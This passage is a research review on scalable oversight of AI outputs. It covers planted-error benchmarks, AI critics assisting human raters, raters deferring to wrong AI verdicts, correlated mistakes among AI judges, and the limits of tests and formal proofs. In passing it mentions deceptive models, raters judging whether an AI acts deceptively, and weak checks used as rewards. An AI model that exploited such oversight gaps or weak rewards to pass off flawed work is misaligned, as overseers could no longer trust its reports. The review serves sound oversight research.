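
Researchers who plant an error should, in principle, know where it is. For the graduate-level science part of *FindTheFlaws*, GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions, and experts revised most of them to make the errors subtler. The experts also tried to give each solution one clear first error. But an AI model given the correct and flawed solutions side by side picked the same first error as the solution's author only 74% of the time.

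Builders who plant errors also shape the mix of errors, often more than they intend. *FLAWS* (2025) had two AI models insert errors into scientific papers, then applied a series of filters. In the category "incorrect or incomplete analysis", 54 of one model's 512 valid errors and 43 of the other's 1,110 reached the benchmark. One filter kept 75% of the first model's errors in this category and 15% of the second's. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may differ in kind from those of deceptive models.

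Labels can be wrong even when errors are planted deliberately. Land reports a plainly wrong reference answer in RM-Bench, which tests reward models on errors planted by GPT-4o, and warns that later benchmarks often copy such mistakes from earlier ones.

Natural errors with expert notes are more realistic, but they take a lot of work to label. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) studies mistakes in AI reasoning about physics. People labelled 174 of its 237 chains of reasoning, and two AI models debated where the first error was in every chain. The lead author then settled the label for 42 of them. Researchers have also been slow to record such errors. In *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021), van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues looked at papers presenting text-generating systems at one conference in each of three years. None of the 16 papers from 2010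 analysed the systems' errors, and only 4 of 35 did in 2020.

Expert notes can also be incomplete. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four collections of photographs in which annotators had marked cars, people and other objects. The original labels missed 11% to 42% of the visible objects. The new labels, made by a process designed to miss as little as possible, still missed 4% to 12%. A program that spots one of the missed objects is marked as raising a false alarm, just as the perfect error-finder is. Programs for finding label mistakes had done well on artificial mistakes but struggled with these real ones, which is another reason to doubt that results on planted errors carry over to real ones.

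Automatic checks can confirm that an error exists even if nobody has noticed it. In the programming part of *FindTheFlaws*, GPT-4 put bugs into programs that people had written for competition problems, and the researchers kept only the altered programs that failed the problems' tests. Human programmers recognised 98% of these faulty programs, far above the clinicians' 44%, but the tasks were very different. The programmers had to supply an input on which a program failed, or four on which it worked, so they couldn't just read the code and approve it.

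These checks exist only for some kinds of task, and they don't show what is wrong. In the same part of *FindTheFlaws*, programmers examined explanations that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The programmers' description of the mistake matched the reference description in only 26% of 314 cases.

Builders of evaluation sets could use an automatic check to establish that a model's solution is wrong, then ask experts to find the mistake. When the experts find nothing, the builders should recheck the reference answer and, if it is correct, keep the solution instead of discarding it as *LSR-Ben* did. These solutions can still test whether a critic detects an error, though not whether it identifies the right step. A set built from errors that people caught would leave these solutions out.

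## What helps raters find subtle errors and agree on them?

Making raters agree is easier than making them accurate. In the batch of 1,000 answers, two raters who each catch 30 of the 100 flawed answers, and who miss errors independently, catch 51 between them. If both instead copy the verdicts of a critic that catches 40, each rater improves and they agree on every answer, but together they catch only 40. Higher agreement is therefore weak evidence that a remedy works. Testing raters on answers with known errors gives better evidence, but some of the studies below lack such answers.

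### AI critics

McAleese and colleagues gave raters a critic's comments on a program as a draft of their review. Raters could keep, edit or delete each comment and add new ones. Other raters compared the critiques without knowing who had written them. On natural bugs, they preferred critiques written with the critic's help to those raters wrote alone in 60% of comparisons. The critiques written with help also left out fewer serious problems.

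The critic did about as well alone. Raters preferred its critiques to the unaided rater's in 63% of comparisons, and its critiques were no less comprehensive than the joint ones. The human partner mainly removed false alarms, so the joint critiques contained fewer invented problems than the critic's, though still more than the unaided rater's. Raters deleted comments more often than they added them, which suggests they seldom caught a bug the critic had missed.

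Raters don't always prefer the more accurate critique, and the evidence on accuracy is mixed. Saunders and colleagues' critic cut the share of planted flaws that raters missed from 73% to 55%. But McAleese and colleagues found that their critic did not significantly help raters pick the correct one of two solutions to hard programming-contest problems, where automatic tests had already shown which was correct. They suspect this was because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get solutions that were hard to tell apart, but used only one critique of each. The critic was also an early version, so the result is weak evidence about what critics in 2026 could do.

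Critics also take time, because someone has to check their false alarms. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques listing more problems include more real bugs but also more invented ones. They could adjust the critiques' length but didn't know which balance between the two would be best for training. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), on code review by AI agents, cites earlier work in which about 60–70% of AI comments remained unresolved, though some of those comments may have been correct but trivial.

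### Help that makes raters defer

Later studies compared raters' accuracy where the AI was right with their accuracy where it was wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Some raters worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from the AI model Claude Sonnet, or a breakdown of the task into smaller questions by Google's Gemini, usually with answers already filled in. Compared with unaided raters, the majority verdict of three raters changed as follows:

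| Help from the AI | Accuracy overall | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three candidate answers | −0.8 points | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |
| Smaller questions | +2.0 points | +11.5 points | −14.4 points |

Raters corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes when they had help, although the overall figures suggest that it made little difference. Unaided raters were right on 37% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 21% for raters who saw its candidate answers. On detailed plans that were unsafe, misses rose from 10% without help to 19% with candidate answers and 15% with smaller questions. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

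Shuffling the candidates and hiding which one the AI favoured did little to prevent deference. When the AI's favourite was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a milder version of the same pattern on 122 questions about which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. Showing raters the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17 points on questions the model got right and 5 points, which wasn't statistically significant, on questions it got wrong.

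Raters may do better if the AI supplies evidence and leaves the verdict to them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested nine kinds of help on a task much closer to ordinary rating, in which people checked the facts in sentences that Gemini had written for users, so the errors were natural. On the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was least confident, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Accuracy rose significantly, to 73.3%, only when raters saw search results and quotations from web pages without the AI's reasoning or verdict. These raters did better than unaided raters where the fact-checker's verdict was right and no worse where it was wrong.

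When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right 84% to 86% of the time where the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out.

In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and the full display, with verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate. Practice improved accuracy more than any kind of help in the study did, although the raters in the last round may have differed from those in the first.

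Evidence can still help reviewers when it comes with a verdict, as a trial outside AI rating shows. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt-collection files against legal requirements. Some of them got an AI's recommendation on each requirement, linked to highlighted passages in the files. They were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than the others, and gained most on requirements that meant searching many pages. However, people had written the files, and the students had a list of exactly what to look for, which a rater reading a chatbot's answer doesn't have.

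### A second pass

A company can also have someone reread the answer with the first rater's marks in view. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tried this with professional translators who mark errors in machine translations of news. Each translator revised their own earlier marks, a colleague's, or an AI system's, without being told whose marks they were.

When translators reviewed their own error marks, they deleted about 10% of them and added new ones equal to 30% to 41% of the original number. When they reviewed a colleague's marks, they deleted 21% to 25% and added 55% to 59%. If the new marks are right, most of the benefit of reviewing therefore seems to come from finding errors that the first pass missed.

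Riley and colleagues had no list of true errors, so they used agreement as a stand-in for quality. To avoid comparing people who had seen each other's marks, they compared one translator's revision of their own work with another's revision of a third person's:

| | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overlap of marks (F1) before revision | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Overlap of marks (F1) after revision | 0.36 | 0.39 |
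| Agreement on which translation is better, before | 53% | 57% |
| Agreement on which translation is better, after | 57% | 66% |

The overlap may have increased partly because raters marked more text. If two people each mark a random 10% of a text, their F1 score is about 0.10, and if they each mark 15%, it is about 0.15. It is harder to explain this way why raters also agreed more on which translation was better.

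A second reader may trust the first too much. To test this, Riley and colleagues inserted false error marks into one document in each language pair, on short stretches of text where no translator had found an error. Translators left 12.8% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. Individual translators varied widely. The median translator kept 9% in one language pair and 14% in the other, but one kept 79%. Because a program chose the stretches at random, these marks were probably easier to reject than a critic's plausible false alarm.

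A second human pass requires another reading. Riley and colleagues don't compare it with pooling the marks of two independent translators, which would take roughly the same amount of work and avoid the risk of deferring to earlier marks. Starting from an AI system's marks took 2% to 12% less time than starting from nothing, and the results usually agreed better with the revised human marks. The AI systems had found far fewer errors than the translators, who added 1.7 to 2 times as many marks as they had received.

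### Narrower questions, specialists and time

A narrow question such as "Does this function return separate lists?" directs the rater's attention to one property and leaves little room for differences of taste, unlike "Is this a good answer?". But it can raise accuracy only for errors that somebody thought to ask about. Kamoi and colleagues' raters did well with narrow criteria, but they were trained specialists working on short tasks with many errors, so we can't credit the criteria alone.

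The clearest comparison of broad and narrow instructions involves AI reviewers. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in research papers and had two openly available models review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check specific things, such as the numbers in the abstract against those in the tables. The models were old by 2026 standards, and people may respond differently.

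The closest test with human raters is a second condition in Xu and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-5-mini split each task into smaller questions and passed the doubtful ones to raters. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and 10 points on factual searches, but fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are very uncertain because each comes from a small part of the 122 questions. The split made no difference to spotting deception, because the smaller questions didn't address it. When the task was to decide whether an AI was acting suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the smaller questions were about gardening, not about whether the AI was being deceptive.

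A reference description gives the rater more information than a narrow question because it identifies the error. It is useful for checking whether a critic or a trainee has found a known bug, but it can't help anyone find a new error. McAleese and colleagues didn't test its effect on agreement separately.

Specialists can recognise errors that a general rater would miss, but expertise doesn't guarantee that they will, as the clinicians' results in *FindTheFlaws* showed. The studies of AI help by Jain, Xu and Shi used raters from a general online pool, so specialists might defer to the AI less than those raters did, or need less help.

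More time should reduce the misses that come from not reading or not looking things up. Worledge and colleagues estimate that attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each debt-collection file. Research assistants spent an average of 14 minutes on each of 188 files that the court had approved. In 4% of the files they found a major defect that should have prevented approval, and in 32% they found errors that needed correction. But they also had detailed guidelines, and each file got three independent readings. None of these studies compared groups of raters who did the same task and differed only in their time limits. Time alone isn't enough, as shown by McAleese and colleagues' raters, who typically took 50 minutes.

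### AI judges and their shared mistakes

An AI judge doesn't get bored and can read every line, but it may have learned the same false things as the model it is judging. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine AI judges mark other models' answers to exam questions without an answer key. They also measured how similar each judge was to each model by how much more often the two gave the same answer, right or wrong, than would be expected from their accuracy.

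Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Using a judge from another company doesn't fully solve the problem, because Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

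The newer judges in Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, fit that trend. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

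effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 3 and ρ = 0.56, this gives an effective number of 1.4. The effective number measures how much the votes reduce random error, not their accuracy. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones raised it from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three judges above.

Better ways of combining votes recover little of the accuracy that judges lose by making the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine older AI judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 people only 90.9% of the time. Weighted votes and the Dawid–Skene model closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Some of the sentence pairs were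 contentious, so part of the mismatch with people may be differences of interpretation.

AI judges with different designs may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary AI judges with cheap models that return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On the most confident errors of one of these models, 96% of the ordinary judges' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Passing that model's uncertain cases to an ordinary judge saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

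Human raters are useful alongside AI judges because human and AI mistakes overlap less than the mistakes of two AI models. In Shi and colleagues' data, human and AI errors had a correlation of about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two AI models. Sonnet alone was right on 65% of questions, and unaided raters on 63%. Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the raters would have been right on 78%.

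### Choosing which answers people review

An AI judge's confidence may help determine when to use its verdict and when to use human raters' instead. Jain and colleagues accepted their fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the majority verdict of human raters for the other 15% of sentences. Accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters also saw quotations. Practice may explain part of the second increase, because the ratings made with quotations came from a later round. By the final round, the AI and raters without quotations together reached 90.3%.

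Shi and colleagues had less success. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. Routing depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. This was fairly true of Jain and colleagues' fact-checker, but in Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, GPT-5-mini's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

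An evaluation often needs only an average, such as the share of a model's answers that are flawed. In Kim's two-stage design, an AI judge rates every answer and people review a random sample. This can reduce the number of human reviews needed by assigning more of them to the types of answers for which the AI predicts human ratings less well. Suppose there are 500 answers of each of two types, and the AI ratings account for 80% of the variation in human ratings for one type and 30% for the other. Matching the precision of 200 human reviews without AI would take 94 reviews, with 33 for the first type and 61 for the second. By the same formula, splitting the reviews evenly between the two types would take about 101.

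The best share of each type to review is proportional to the square root of the variation that the AI ratings leave unexplained. The savings over spreading reviews evenly are modest: 12.9% in Kim's most favourable case, where the AI ratings account for 80% of the variation in one type and 10% in the other, and just over 2% when the figures are 60% and 30%. The design corrects an average but not the individual labels, so it doesn't clean the data for a reward model. If people and the AI judge miss the same errors, their ratings agree closely, and the formula assigns fewer reviews to those answers.

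### What a machine check leaves to people

Machine checks don't depend on a reader's attention. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and checks only whether the result matches the expected one, so a test of what `n_lists(3)` returns passes the version with the shared list.

*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) had AI models reproduce 212 small changes to open-source programs. Depending on the model, between 2 and 32 of the results failed to compile, which raters don't need to check for because the compiler reports it. Comparing the AI's code with the human version also revealed problems that the automatic checks had missed.

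A formal proof can cover every possible input. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that each step follows from the axioms and definitions, so nobody has to search hundreds of steps for one bad one, the way the graders of mathematical proofs did. People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant.

Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list has nothing out of order, and a proof checker will rightly accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Such an omission is easy to miss, but a careful reader has a better chance of noticing it in a specification of a line or two than in a long program.

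The choice of formal model can also hide a fault. Many proof systems treat a list as a fixed mathematical value, so they do not distinguish three empty lists from three references to one empty list. A proof that `n_lists` is correct would succeed for both versions, and someone who knows how Python stores lists would have to point out that the model leaves out later changes to the lists.

Writing good tests and specifications takes skilled work, and a mistake in one affects every answer it checks, as happened with the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Weak checks also make poor rewards, as Wen and colleagues' programming experiment showed.
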